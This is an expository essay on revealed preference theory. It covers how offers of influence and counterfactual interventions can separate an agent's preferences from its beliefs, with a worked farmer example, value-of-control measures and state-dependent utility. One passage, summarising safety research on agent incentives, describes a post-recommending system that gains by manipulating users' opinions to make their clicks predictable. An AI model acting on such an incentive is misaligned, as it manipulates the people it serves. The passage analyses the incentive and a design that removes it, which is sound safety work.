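# Causal influence and counterfactual tests as ways to reveal an agent's preferences

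## What does a choice between options reveal, and what does it leave out?

A revealed preference is one that an observer ascribes to an agent based on what the agent chooses or would choose. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to describe what consumers buy without appealing to utility, which many economists then thought nobody could measure. He relied instead on a consistency condition, which Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, states roughly as follows: a shopper who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another will buy the other only when she can't afford the first. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition in 1950 until it had the same consequences for demand as the older theory of utility, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct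 a utility function from a finite set of purchases.

People's choices can reveal their preferences among goods they pick for themselves. But people also care about things they have no say in, such as the weather or the result of a war, and here there are no choices to observe. An investigator can instead give the agent some power over the outcome and see whether the agent uses it, or change the agent's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes too. These tests can also help with questions that an ordinary choice leaves open.

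Take a farmer who must decide in spring what to sow. Her options, meaning the things she can choose to do, are maize and barley. She does not know whether June will be wet or dry. Decision theorists call a fact of this kind a state: the agent is uncertain about it, and it helps to settle how things turn out. An outcome is a way things may turn out that she may care about, whether or not she can choose it. A good maize harvest is an outcome, and so is a wet June. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by the probability she gives it. Suppose her utilities are these:

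| | Wet June | Dry June |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 0 |
| Barley | 6 | 4 |

If she gives a wet June the probability *p*, the expected utility of maize is 10*p* and that of barley is 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p*, so maize has the higher expected utility when *p* is above one half. Expected utility theory models her as choosing the option with the higher expected utility. Thoma (2021) explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most decision theorists treat preferences as basic and derive the numbers from them. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough, a theorem guarantees that some set of utilities and probabilities fits them. An observer who sees the farmer sow maize may therefore conclude that maize had the higher expected utility for her, and may predict that she will sow it again if nothing changes, but can infer much less about why.

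### Outcomes that were never on offer

With the utilities above, the farmer wants rain whichever crop she has planted. But suppose that a wet June also floods her house, which lowers her utility by 12. In a wet June, maize now has a utility of −2 and barley −6, so she would rather have a dry June with either crop. Her choice of crop doesn't change, because the flood lowers the expected utility of both options by 12*p* and the difference between them is still 8*p* − 4. As long as the flood's effect is simply added to the other utilities, a farmer who hopes for rain and one who dreads it will sow the same crop at every value of *p*, so their crop choices can't distinguish them. We could distinguish them by offering an option that made rain more likely but slightly reduced their utility in some other way.

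In a game, a player's move rules out some results and the opponent then chooses among the rest, so a theory of the game has to assign the player utilities for results that the opponent chooses. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, used game theory as an especially vivid example of what goes wrong when economists refuse to speak of subjective states, and concluded that they should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

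Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, push the difficulty further with a deliberately absurd case. Imagine a person who picks cake over painful death whenever she has the choice, but who would be happier to have death imposed on her than to have cake imposed on her. Her utility depends on the menu as well as on the item:

- *u*(cake | cake and death available) > *u*(death | cake and death available)
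- *u*(death | only death available) > *u*(cake | only cake available)

Nothing she does can reveal the second ranking. Letting her choose between a menu with only cake and a menu with only death does not help, because both outcomes are still available to her when she makes that choice. Nobody believes that anyone has such preferences, but Köszegi and Rabin use the example to show that inferring a ranking from choices always requires some assumption that choices cannot check, however reasonable it may be. Inferring preferences from offers of influence also requires such an assumption. A farmer who can influence the rain might feel differently about a drought she had brought on her neighbours than about one she had no part in. This is probably a small worry in most cases, but giving her more choices will not remove it.

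### Belief mixed with desire

Hausman's best-known objection to inferring preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas but may still leave the apple in the bowl because she thinks it is wax. An observer would be equally misled by someone who picks up a wax apple believing it is real, since that choice doesn't show a preference for wax.

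Schwarz thinks that describing the options as the agent believes them to be won't fix this, because all-or-nothing belief is too coarse. Someone who suspects that the apple is wax will take it or leave it depending on how strong her suspicion is and how much she would mind a mouthful of wax. The natural repair is to treat the apple as a gamble that yields fruit in one state and wax in the other. But then different combinations of probabilities and preferences can explain the same choice, and an observer sees only the choice. In the farmer's first table, maize gains her 4 over barley if June is wet and loses her 4 if it is dry, so sowing maize fits a farmer who gives rain a probability of 0.6. It fits equally well a farmer who gives rain a probability of only 0.3 but would gain 12 from maize in a wet year, since 0.3 × 12 is more than 0.7 × 4.

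If the observer already knows what the agent wants, belief can be worked out from behaviour. An early demonstration stands in Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926), an essay that founded much of modern decision theory. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is right, and sees someone far off across the fields whom he could ask. Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f*(*d*) the inconvenience of walking a distance *d* to ask. If he trusts his own opinion, to degree *p*, he can expect *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. If he asks, he is sure of *r* − *f*(*d*). At the longest walk he would just be willing to make, the two are equal, which gives

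*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*) / (*r* − *w*).

The distance he is willing to walk doesn't determine his confidence by itself. Suppose the right place is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one, and the longest walk he would make costs him 3. His confidence is then 0.7. If the right place is worth only 6 more, the same walk implies a confidence of 0.5.

Köszegi and Rabin describe a tidier version that uses bets. The investigator draws a number *r* at random between 0 and 1 (a different *r* from Ramsey's), and the person states in advance a cutoff *q*. If *r* falls below *q*, she wins a dollar with probability 1 − *r* if the event happens. Otherwise, she wins a dollar with probability *r* if it doesn't happen. Someone who believes in the event to degree *p* compares *p*(1 − *r*) with (1 − *p*)*r*, and the first is larger exactly when *p* is above *r*, so her best cutoff is her own degree of belief. If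 she sets *q* at 0.55 for tails on a fair coin after six heads in a row, she may think tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy, or she may simply enjoy betting on a change. Köszegi and Rabin find the second explanation silly, and they are surely right about coins. But to infer her belief from *q*, they must assume that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands. That assumption is much less plausible for the farmer, who may well need money more in a drought. Several theorems address whether power over the event itself can replace the assumption.

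### Wanted for itself, or for what it brings

Even a choice made with full knowledge doesn't show why the person made it. If you take an apple and leave a banana, Schwarz notes that you may like apples, want to leave the banana for him, or prefer whatever is on the left, among other possibilities. An observer could guard against error by describing each option in complete detail, including the day of the week and the city, but then no option would ever come up twice and there would be no pattern to find. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz objects that real people care about other things too, and he knows of no good general solution.

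Beck discusses a case from Thoma's work. A woman drinks coffee on Monday because she prefers the taste. On Tuesday she has an important meeting and drinks tea, which she expects to leave her less nervous. The tea is a means to steady her nerves, but her drinking it doesn't show this. Similarly, the farmer who hopes for rain may want it for her maize, and lose interest once someone installs irrigation, or she may just like the land to be green in June. To find out which reason she has, someone has to break the link between the rain and the maize.

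### Ramsey's all-powerful experimenter

Ramsey also imagined an experimenter who could offer a subject anything. He first assumed that the subject has no doubts about anything, and so always does what he believes will have the best total consequences. An experimenter who had the power of the Almighty, and could persuade the subject of it, could offer him as many choices as he liked between entire courses of the world. In this way, Ramsey wrote, "all possible worlds would be put in an order of value". The subject could now choose even between a wet June and a dry one. Persuading the subject matters as much as having the power, because a subject who thought the offers were empty would have no reason to choose according to his wishes.

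This yields only an ordering of worlds. It gives no meaning to the statement that one world is better than a second by as much as a third is better than a fourth. To get numbers, Ramsey let the subject be uncertain and offered either world *α* in any event, or world *β* if some proposition is true and world *γ* if it is false. He first needed a proposition for the condition that the subject does not care about in its own right, which he called ethically neutral. For the farmer, a coin toss would qualify but rain would not.

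1. Find an ethically neutral proposition that the subject believes to degree one half. The sign is that he prefers *α* to *β*, or the reverse, and yet does not mind whether he gets *α* if the proposition is true and *β* if it is false, or the other way round.
2. Use it to compare differences in value. If he is indifferent between "*α* if true, *δ* if false" and "*β* if true, *γ* if false", then *α* + *δ* = *β* + *γ*, so the gap between *α* and *β* equals the gap between *γ* and *δ*. Enough comparisons of this kind, with some axioms of consistency, put every world on a numerical scale.
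3. Use the scale to measure belief in any proposition at all. If he is indifferent between *α* for certain and "*β* if true, *γ* if false", his degree of belief is (*α* − *γ*) / (*β* − *γ*).

At the last step the condition no longer has to be neutral, because *β* already includes the truth of the proposition and *γ* its falsity. The condition can therefore be something the agent cares about, such as rain. But Ramsey had to assume that for any value there is a world with that value in which it rains and another in which it does not, and that the experimenter can offer both. A real investigator can offer very few of these worlds.

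Ramsey also saw that proposing a bet, even in a modest experiment, may change the opinion it is meant to measure, much as a test charge disturbs the electric field it is meant to detect.

### Giving influence and changing circumstances

An investigator who is not omnipotent can still give the agent influence, which is the power to change an event's probability within some range. An offer of influence is an option to change the probability of an outcome by a stated amount for a stated price. For example, the farmer may pay ten pounds to raise the chance of a wet June from 40 to 50 per cent. Such an offer lets the agent's choices affect an outcome she could otherwise only hope for, though it is a small part of what Ramsey's experimenter offers.

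The other procedure is the counterfactual probe, in which the investigator leaves the agent's powers alone and changes something in her circumstances. A causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, makes clear what sort of change this has to be. Suppose that the farmer sows maize in years when the forecast promises rain. She may be following the forecast. She may also be reading the spring sky for herself, as the forecasters do. With both possibilities drawn in, the diagram has three variables:

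- Spring weather → Forecast
- Spring weather → Crop
- Forecast → Crop

Watching her for years will show that she sows maize more often when the forecast is promising, but not which arrow explains the pattern. So the investigator tosses a coin each spring to decide whether to give her a wet forecast or a dry one. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. It removes the arrow from spring weather to forecast and leaves the other two in place. If her sowing still follows the forecast, then the forecast affects it, but if her sowing follows only the spring weather, she was ignoring the forecast.

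In the diagram, the coin-toss forecast changes an input to the farmer's decision, while an offer of influence adds an arrow from her decision to an event she could not affect before. Ramsey's warning applies to both procedures. For example, a farmer who learns about the coin toss will sensibly ignore the forecast, and the investigator might then mistake this for indifference.

### What a preference is

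Philosophers of economics disagree about what such tests would detect. On the behavioural view, "she prefers A to B" just means that she chooses A, or would choose A, when both are available. Thoma defends this view on practical grounds. People choose out of habit, after long thought, on impulse or from a sense of duty, and researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that describes consistent choice without specifying its causes covers all these cases. Thoma also argues that the theory needs very finely described options, such as coffee on a morning when one is not running late and there is enough left for the flatmate, and she doubts that people have mental attitudes that detailed.

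On the mentalist view, preferences are states of mind that help to produce choices. Hausman takes a preference to be a comparison of two options that considers everything the agent thinks relevant. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) treat preferences like electrons, as real things that nobody observes directly. Mentalists make two arguments. The first is the argument from belief, as with the wax apple. The second is that a preference cannot explain a choice if it is only a pattern of choice. As Beck says, if "she prefers the vegetarian dish" means only that she chooses it, then explaining her choice by her preference amounts to saying that she chose it because she chose it.

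Defenders of the behavioural view have answers to both objections. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that a description of the agent's options must draw on her beliefs, but holds that preference itself can still be understood behaviourally. Schwarz is not convinced. Someone who knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which, will drink the petrol, even though "water or petrol" describes her options just as she would. On explanation, Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, first argued that unifying many facts can be a way of explaining them. She later made the stronger claim that dispositions to choose can be causes, using Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. In the model, each agent stays where it is if the share of its neighbours who are of its own kind reaches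 a threshold, and otherwise moves. With two groups of about equal size, thresholds below one third leave the map looking random and thresholds above one third produce segregation. Intervening on the thresholds changes the pattern, and on a broadly counterfactual account of causal explanation, that is enough for the thresholds to explain the pattern, without any description of what goes on in the agents' minds.

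Beck, who sides with the mentalists, returns to the coffee drinker and supposes that an observer meets her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every recorded choice but be wrong about what produces those choices. This seems a good objection to anyone who counts only the choices an agent has made. It has less force against Thoma and Vredenburgh, who also count the choices she would make. They can agree that the record is incomplete and that the way to complete it is to schedule a meeting for her and see what she chooses.

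Behaviourists and mentalists can therefore both use offers of influence and counterfactual probes, and can largely agree on what results to expect. If the farmer pays for a better chance of rain, the behaviourist learns something about her pattern of choice that no crop decision could have shown. The mentalist treats the payment as evidence that she wanted rain before the offer was made, and will also consider what she says about it, since mentalists count verbal reports and psychological findings as evidence too. The two views differ more over a farmer who will never get such an offer. The mentalist can simply say that she wants rain, while the behaviourist has to say that she would pay for it if she believed that paying worked, which brings her beliefs back into the account of her preference. Thoma's concession may cover this belief, as one about what the option is. Hausman would presumably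 take the need to mention it as support for mentalism.

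## How does a chance to change what happens reveal a preference between outcomes?

The farmer has sown barley and can do nothing more about her crop. An investigator now offers to raise the chance of a wet June, at a price. Let *A* be a wet June with everything it would bring her, and *B* a dry one. The present chance of *A* is *q*, the offer raises it by *d*, and paying costs her *c* in utility. Her expected utility is

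- *q* × *u*(*A*) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(*B*) if she declines
- (*q* + *d*) × *u*(*A*) + (1 − *q* − *d*) × *u*(*B*) − *c* if she accepts.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *d*[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)] − *c*, so the offer is worth taking when *d*[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)] is greater than *c*. At the highest price she would pay, *c*\*, the two sides are equal, which gives

*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) = *c*\* / *d*.

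Her price does not depend on the starting chance *q*, which is convenient. Ramsey worried that proposing a bet might change the opinion it was meant to measure. Here the offer may well make her think rain is more likely, but her price stays the same as long as her belief about the size of the shift does not change.

A single yes or no sets a bound on the difference in utility. If she accepts a shift of 0.2 at a price of 3 and refuses it at 5, the difference lies between 15 and 25. To get an exact figure, the investigator can adapt the random draw that Köszegi and Rabin describe for beliefs. She names the highest price she would pay, he draws a price at random, and she buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than hers. She does best to name her true highest price, because a higher figure could make her buy at a loss and a lower one could make her miss a bargain.

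### A worked example

Suppose each extra pound is worth the same to her, however many she has and whatever happens, so that pounds can serve as the unit of utility. She would pay at most £4 to raise the probability of a wet June by 0.2, and at most £10 to raise the probability of the village school staying open by the same amount.

| Outcomes | Shift she believes in | Top price | Implied difference |
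|---|---|---|---|
| Wet June over dry June | 0.2 | £4 | 20 |
| School open over school closed | 0.2 | £10 | 50 |
| Wet June over dry June | 0.1 | £4 | 40 |

The first two rows imply that the school matters 2.5 times as much to her as the rain. The third row is for a farmer who privately thinks the investigator can manage only half of the 0.2 he promises. Her £4 then implies a difference of 40, but an investigator who divides by 0.2 will get 20. If she halves all his promises, both differences double and the ratio stays at 2.5, but if she doubts only his power over the weather, the ratio falls to 1.25. When the investigator controls the outcome, as he can't with rain, he can remove most of the doubt, for example by settling the matter with a draw from a hundred balls and letting her pay to replace twenty black ones with white.

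Her prices for moving the same amount of probability should also add up. If she would pay £4 to move it from *B* to *A* and £10 to move it from a third outcome *C* to *B*, she should pay £14 to move it from *C* to *A*, because *u*(*A*) − *u*(*C*) is the sum of the other two differences. The investigator can check this without outside information. If the prices don't add up, that suggests she understood one of the outcomes differently in different offers, or that a pound was not always worth the same to her.

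It matters that she had already sown. If she could still choose her crop, then with the utilities from the earlier table, raising the chance of a wet June from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase the expected utility of her better crop from 4.8 to 5, a gain of 0.2. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 1, because she would then sow maize and have far more to gain from rain. The same shift would be worth five times as much to her, although her utilities had not changed. An investigator can avoid this problem by making the offer after she has made her other decisions. Otherwise he has to work out how she would revise them.

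### Is it only another option?

Offering an agent influence over what happens introduces a comparison that no earlier menu contained. Accepting or declining the offer is still a choice from a menu, so all the general difficulties with inferring preferences from choices apply, including the possibility that the agent's preferences depend on the menu.

As the flooded house example showed, her choice of crop does not reveal a gain or loss *k* that rain brings whatever she has sown. An offer that shifts the chance of rain by *d* changes her expected utility by *dk*, in addition to any change through the crop, so the price she will pay depends on *k*. For the farmer who has sown barley and whose house is safe from flooding, *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) is 2, and she will pay up to 0.2 to raise the chance of rain by 0.1. For the farmer whose house floods when it rains, the difference is −10, and she will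 pay up to 1 to lower the chance by 0.1.

### The wizard and the clairvoyant

Decision analysts, who build models to help people and companies with hard choices, put a price on influence to learn which uncertainties in a model were worth doing something about. Shachter and Heckerman (2010) recount in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* that in 1990 James Matheson imagined a wizard who could control an uncertain variable for a fee. The value of control is the most that the decision maker should pay the wizard. A related, older measure is the value of information, which is the most that the decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to report the variable before the decision.

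Both are differences between the best one can do with help and the best one can do without it. Write *π* for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing on the basis of what one has observed, and *g* for a rule that settles how the variable *X* behaves. Then

- value of control of *X* = max over *π* and *g* of E[*U* with *g* in force] − max over *π* of E[*U*]
- value of information about *X* = max of E[*U*] over policies that may depend on *X* − max of E[*U*] over policies that may not.

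Shachter and Heckerman point out that such a difference is also the most a decision maker would pay the wizard if she maximises expected total value, or the expectation of an increasing exponential function of it. The exponential function describes someone whose attitude to a gamble doesn't change as she gets richer or poorer. For other people, paying the wizard may itself change how much they mind the remaining risks.

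The two farmers show how the measures differ. Suppose neither has sown yet and each assigns a probability of 0.4 to a wet June.

| | No flood | House floods in a wet June |
|---|---|---|
| Best without help | 4.8 (barley) | 0 (barley) |
| With the clairvoyant | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| With the wizard | 10 (wet June, maize) | 4 (dry June, barley) |
| Value of information | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Value of control | 5.2 | 4 |

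Both farmers would pay the clairvoyant the same fee, since his report helps them pick a crop but can't protect the house. The amount an agent will pay to know about an event is therefore a poor guide to which outcome it hopes for. The value of control is also positive for both farmers, and its size alone would not show which outcome each hopes for, so we have to look at what each asks the wizard to do.

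Controlling a variable can also make it less informative. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section, describes an agent that may hear a report suggesting a fire, can check for smoke, which lowers its utility by 20, and must decide whether to call for help. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent can see whether there is a fire and then make or prevent smoke, the figure rises to −2.0, but the gain comes from seeing the fire. If it has to control the smoke without seeing whether there is a fire, the figure falls to −23.2, because smoke that the agent controls is not evidence of a fire. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.6 in utility to have the smoke left alone, and an observer would be wrong to infer that it prefers natural smoke for its own sake.

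A forecast raises a similar difficulty. Shachter and Heckerman consider a firm that must choose its stock after seeing a forecast of demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing to the firm, because demand doesn't change and the forecast no longer gives any information about it. The firm would gain from choosing how the forecast depends on demand, which at best is worth as much as clairvoyance. They call the value of fixing a variable the "value of do", after Judea Pearl's operator for an intervention, and the value of choosing how it depends on its causes the "value of control". The two are equal when nothing else in the model causes the variable, as with the farmer's June. Both differ in general from the value of hearing good news. If you learn that you will pay no income tax this year, you have quite possibly lost your job, whereas choosing to pay none would save you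 money without affecting your job.

Few real offers come close to giving complete control over what happens. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, describe interventions by their purity and quality, and use quality to model imperfect ones. An intervention is pure if it affects everything else only through its target. An offer to raise the chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.5 is low in quality but may still be pure.

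### Finding control incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, start with an agent whose goal they know and work out which variables it would gain from controlling, which is the reverse of inferring an agent's preferences from what it chooses to influence. They use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing.

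In a later post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with Mr Jones, who wants green grass. Each morning he sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has come, then decides whether to turn on the sprinkler.

- Weather → Forecast → Sprinkler → Grass
- Weather → Grass
- Newspaper → Sprinkler

Decision analysts already knew that controlling a variable can be worth something only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the agent's utility. But the newspaper also meets that condition, because it has a chain through the sprinkler. Everitt and colleagues first delete any arrow into the decision from an observation that cannot help the agent choose well. They then prove that controlling a variable can have positive value in the diagram exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to utility. The newspaper fails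 this stricter test, but the weather passes, as does the forecast, which Mr Jones would like to be more accurate.

The word "admits" matters because the theorem concerns only the arrows. A surviving chain means that control is valuable for some choice of numbers, but not necessarily for every choice. Suppose rain raises the farmer's utility by 2 through her barley and lowers it by 2 through a damp cellar. Two chains lead from rain to her utility, but she will pay nothing to influence the rain. The inference in the other direction is safer. An agent that pays to control a variable presumably believes that the variable affects something it cares about through some chain, unless something besides the variable affected how much it would pay.

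Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather but has no means of doing so. For variables within an agent's reach, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. Imagine splitting the decision into two copies. One copy, *d*, reaches the world only through *X*, and the other has all the remaining effects. Write *U*(*X*<sub>*d*</sub>) for the utility that results. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy *π* and given what the agent has observed,

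E<sub>*π*</sub>[*U*(*X*<sub>*d*</sub>)] ≠ E<sub>*π*</sub>[*U*].

A diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to utility. The main example is a system that picks posts for a user and scores a point for every click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. If the designers instead score the system by the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, the chain through the changed opinions disappears. This removes the incentive, provided that the model correctly predicts what the original user would have clicked.

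The definition excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy alters *X* in the same way, the agent has no incentive to control *X* if nothing it values depends on *X*. Observing that an agent's behaviour has some effect is therefore not enough to infer that the agent prefers that effect. The farmer's tractor wakes her neighbour at five every morning, and would under any sensible plan for the farm, but she has no wish to wake him. An investigator could check this by offering to silence the tractor for free and seeing whether she would pay to keep the noise.

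Everitt and colleagues state that a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, whereas a price can. Their theorems also cover only a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues report progress since then on problems with several decisions, including a complete criterion for the value of information when one agent remembers enough of its past. Other agents are harder to accommodate, because they may change their own behaviour when they learn what the first agent can now see or do. In one common design for learning systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor is trained to get a good score, and the critic is trained to predict the actual reward. Together, these objectives make the actor behave as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although it has no such incentive under the single-agent definition. The researchers suggest using the single-decision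 criterion only where nothing else adapts to the change. The price test needs the same condition. If the farmer's neighbours find out that she can buy rain, the most she will pay will depend partly on how she expects them to respond.

### What else can get into the price

An agent may like or dislike intervening, whatever the outcome. Suppose acting adds *a* to the farmer's utility, where *a* is positive if she enjoys acting and negative if she dislikes it, and let Δ = *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*). Her top price for a shift towards *A* is then *d*Δ + *a*, which no longer measures Δ alone. The investigator can also offer her an equal shift towards *B*, for which her top price is −*d*Δ + *a*. Half the difference between the two prices is *d*Δ, and half their sum is *a*.

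Suppose she would pay 6 for a shift of 0.2 towards a wet June, and would need to be paid 2 to accept the same shift towards a dry one. Her prices are then 6 and −2, so the shift itself is worth 4 to her (*d*Δ), a wet June is worth 20 more than a dry one (Δ), and she values making either shift at an extra 2 (*a*). From the first offer alone, the investigator would have put Δ at 30. He can check *a* with an offer that has no effect on the outcome, such as a lever she knows is disconnected. If she will pay 2 to pull it, she likes pulling levers. If she will pay nothing, the extra 2 came from something that only real influence gave her, perhaps a sense of power. A price of zero in both directions, with no liking for the lever, fits an agent who is indifferent between the outcomes, but it may also fit one who has no preference between them at all.

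Two other designs achieve the same result. The investigator can require her to pull one of two levers, so that she acts whichever she chooses and *a* cancels out. He can also vary the size of the shift. If she pays 6 for a shift of 0.2 and 10 for a shift of 0.4, she pays 4 more for the extra 0.2, so Δ is again 20. The remaining 2 is what she would pay for a shift of zero.

Side effects need a different remedy. Shachter and Heckerman recall W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. He had valued a change to his wealth alone, but the intervention he received also affected his happiness in another way. They also give the example of a software upgrade that fixes some bugs and introduces others. The farmer may be willing to pay only 4 for cloud seeding because the rain is worth 7 to her and she would pay 3 to avoid the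 noise of the aircraft. If the investigator flies the aircraft without their chemicals and she would pay 3 to stop the flights, he can add that 3 back to her price for seeding. He can also offer the same shift by another method and see whether the price changes. He would want to remove only the effects of the method and keep those of the rain itself, because a flood caused by a wet June is part of the outcome he is trying to price.

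Investigators often ask an agent to give up effort, time or some other reward in exchange for influence, but the agent may not find this as unwelcome as they intended. A farmer who walks to the next village to make rain more likely may have wanted the walk anyway. Investigators can check by first finding out how much money she would take to make the walk for no other reason. Where that isn't possible, using one currency for all the offers still helps. Suppose each mile lowers her utility by *m* units, and she would walk at most 4 miles for one 0.2 shift in probability and 10 miles for another of the same size. The implied differences in utility are 20*m* and 50*m*, and their ratio is 2.5 whatever *m* is. This works only if the tenth mile is no worse than the first, and if giving up a mile's effort (or a pound) lowers her utility as much in a wet year as in a dry one. The second condition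 is a serious one, because the weather she is trying to influence may also change what her money is worth to her.

These designs work best for influences on the price that stay constant from one offer to the next. They help much less when the agent's feelings about an outcome depend on the agent's own part in producing it.

### Comparisons that nobody can offer

John Broome's example of Maurice shows how serious this problem is. As Mamou (2018) describes it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home, so his preferences are circular. He might pay £1 to shift 0.1 of probability from Rome to home, and £1 to shift the same amount from the mountains to Rome. The adding-up rule would then require someone to pay him £2 before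 he accepted the same shift from home to the mountains, but he is willing to pay for that shift too.

Maurice has a defence. Staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and perfectly respectable when he could have gone to Rome. He therefore counts these as two outcomes, and with four outcomes in play his ranking is consistent:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
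4. home, having turned down mountaineering.

This ranking implies that Maurice prefers the first outcome to the third, but no one can give him that choice. If mountaineering is on offer and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering, which is the fourth outcome. Broome calls a preference practical if a choice could express it, and non-practical otherwise. Offering Maurice influence over what happens does not solve the problem. Suppose the investigator gives him a lever that makes it less likely that he will be sent up a mountain and more likely that he will spend the week at home having turned down Rome. If he pulls it, he has used his power to avoid the mountains, which is what he would be ashamed of, so pulling the lever cannot give him the first outcome.

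James Dreier suggested another kind of evidence, which comes from asking Maurice to imagine the impossible choice. He held that Maurice's circle is rational if he would prefer the respectable evening at home. Mamou objects that this imagined preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for the circle to be rational. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome whenever she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, and nothing in her story suggests that she prefers an evening at home to the mountains. Mamou does allow that imagined comparisons may sometimes be evidence. That may be enough for an observer, but the evidence is a report about an imagined case and isn't backed by any payment.

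The case led Broome to worry more generally that if we may always split an outcome in two when the preferences don't fit, no set of preferences can be inconsistent, and the requirement of consistency is empty. The price test has the same problem. If the farmer pays for rain on Monday and for drought on Tuesday, an observer could save any theory by saying that rain bought on a Monday is a different outcome from rain bought on a Tuesday. One of Broome's remedies is to count outcomes as different only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. That would rule out distinctions by day of the week, but surely not the distinction between a drought that happened and one that she caused. There the test can go wrong without her choices forming a circle that would reveal the error.

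A dry June is better by 10 for the farmer with barley in the ground and a house that floods, so she should pay up to 1 for a shift of 0.1 towards it. But a drought would ruin her neighbours, and if guilt about causing it makes her worse off by 10 for each unit of probability she adds, her top price is 0.1 × (10 − 10), which is zero. Varying the size of the shift doesn't help, because her guilt grows in proportion and the price stays at zero. The paired offer does reveal that something is wrong, since she would need a payment of 1 to accept a shift of 0.1 towards rain. But the two prices fit equally well a farmer who doesn't mind what June is like and would feel guilty about causing rain. Only the first farmer would be relieved if June turned out dry by itself, and the investigator can't tell the two apart with any offer that lets them influence the weather.

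## Can influence over events separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

The farmer's price for influence measures her preferences, and her bets reveal her beliefs, only if a pound is worth as much to her in a wet June as in a dry one. Suppose that for any two sums of money *x* and *y*, she does not mind whether she gets *x* if June is dry and *y* if it is wet, or the other way round. It is natural to conclude that she thinks the two equally likely and that money has the same utility *u* for her in both:

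½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*) = ½*u*(*y*) + ½*u*(*x*).

But she may give a dry June a probability of only one third and need money twice as much in a drought. If a payoff has a utility of 1.5*u* in a dry June and 0.75*u* in a wet one, the first bet is worth

⅓ × 1.5*u*(*x*) + ⅔ × 0.75*u*(*y*) = ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*),

exactly as before. The same goes for every other bet on the weather, so no such bet can distinguish the two farmers.

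Decision theorists speak of state-dependent utility when a payoff is worth more or less to the agent depending on which state holds. The rescaling works for any number of states. Let *p*(*s*) be the agent's probability for state *s*, and *f*(*s*) the payoff of bet *f* in that state. Pick any other probabilities *q*(*s*), as long as none is zero, and multiply the utility in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Then

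Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that an observer could even assign all the states equal probability and still fit every choice. He recalls an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in which the agent's apparent probabilities depend on the currency of the bets. On the farm, the currencies could be pounds and sacks of grain. Suppose a sack sells for £20 after a wet June and £40 after a dry one, and the farmer will bet pounds on either at even odds. She is then indifferent between receiving two sacks if June is wet and one sack if it is dry, since each comes to £40. An observer who assumes that a sack always has the same utility will conclude that she gives a dry June a probability of two thirds. An observer who assumes that a pound always has the same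 utility will conclude that she gives it a probability of one half. Neither observer can tell from her choices which assumption is right.

### What Savage's axioms leave open

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage listed axioms for an agent's preferences between bets. If the agent satisfies them, a utility function and a set of probabilities represent its preferences, and both appear to be unique apart from the scale of the utilities. Two of the axioms concern state-dependence. Roughly, the third (P3) requires an agent that prefers one payoff to another to keep that preference within any event that matters to its choices. The fourth (P4) requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on.

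Rescaling can't violate either axiom, because Savage's axioms concern only how the agent ranks bets, and rescaling leaves the expected utility of every bet unchanged. The probabilities look unique because Savage also uses one utility function for all states. The economist Edi Karni calls this choice a convention because no axiom implies it.

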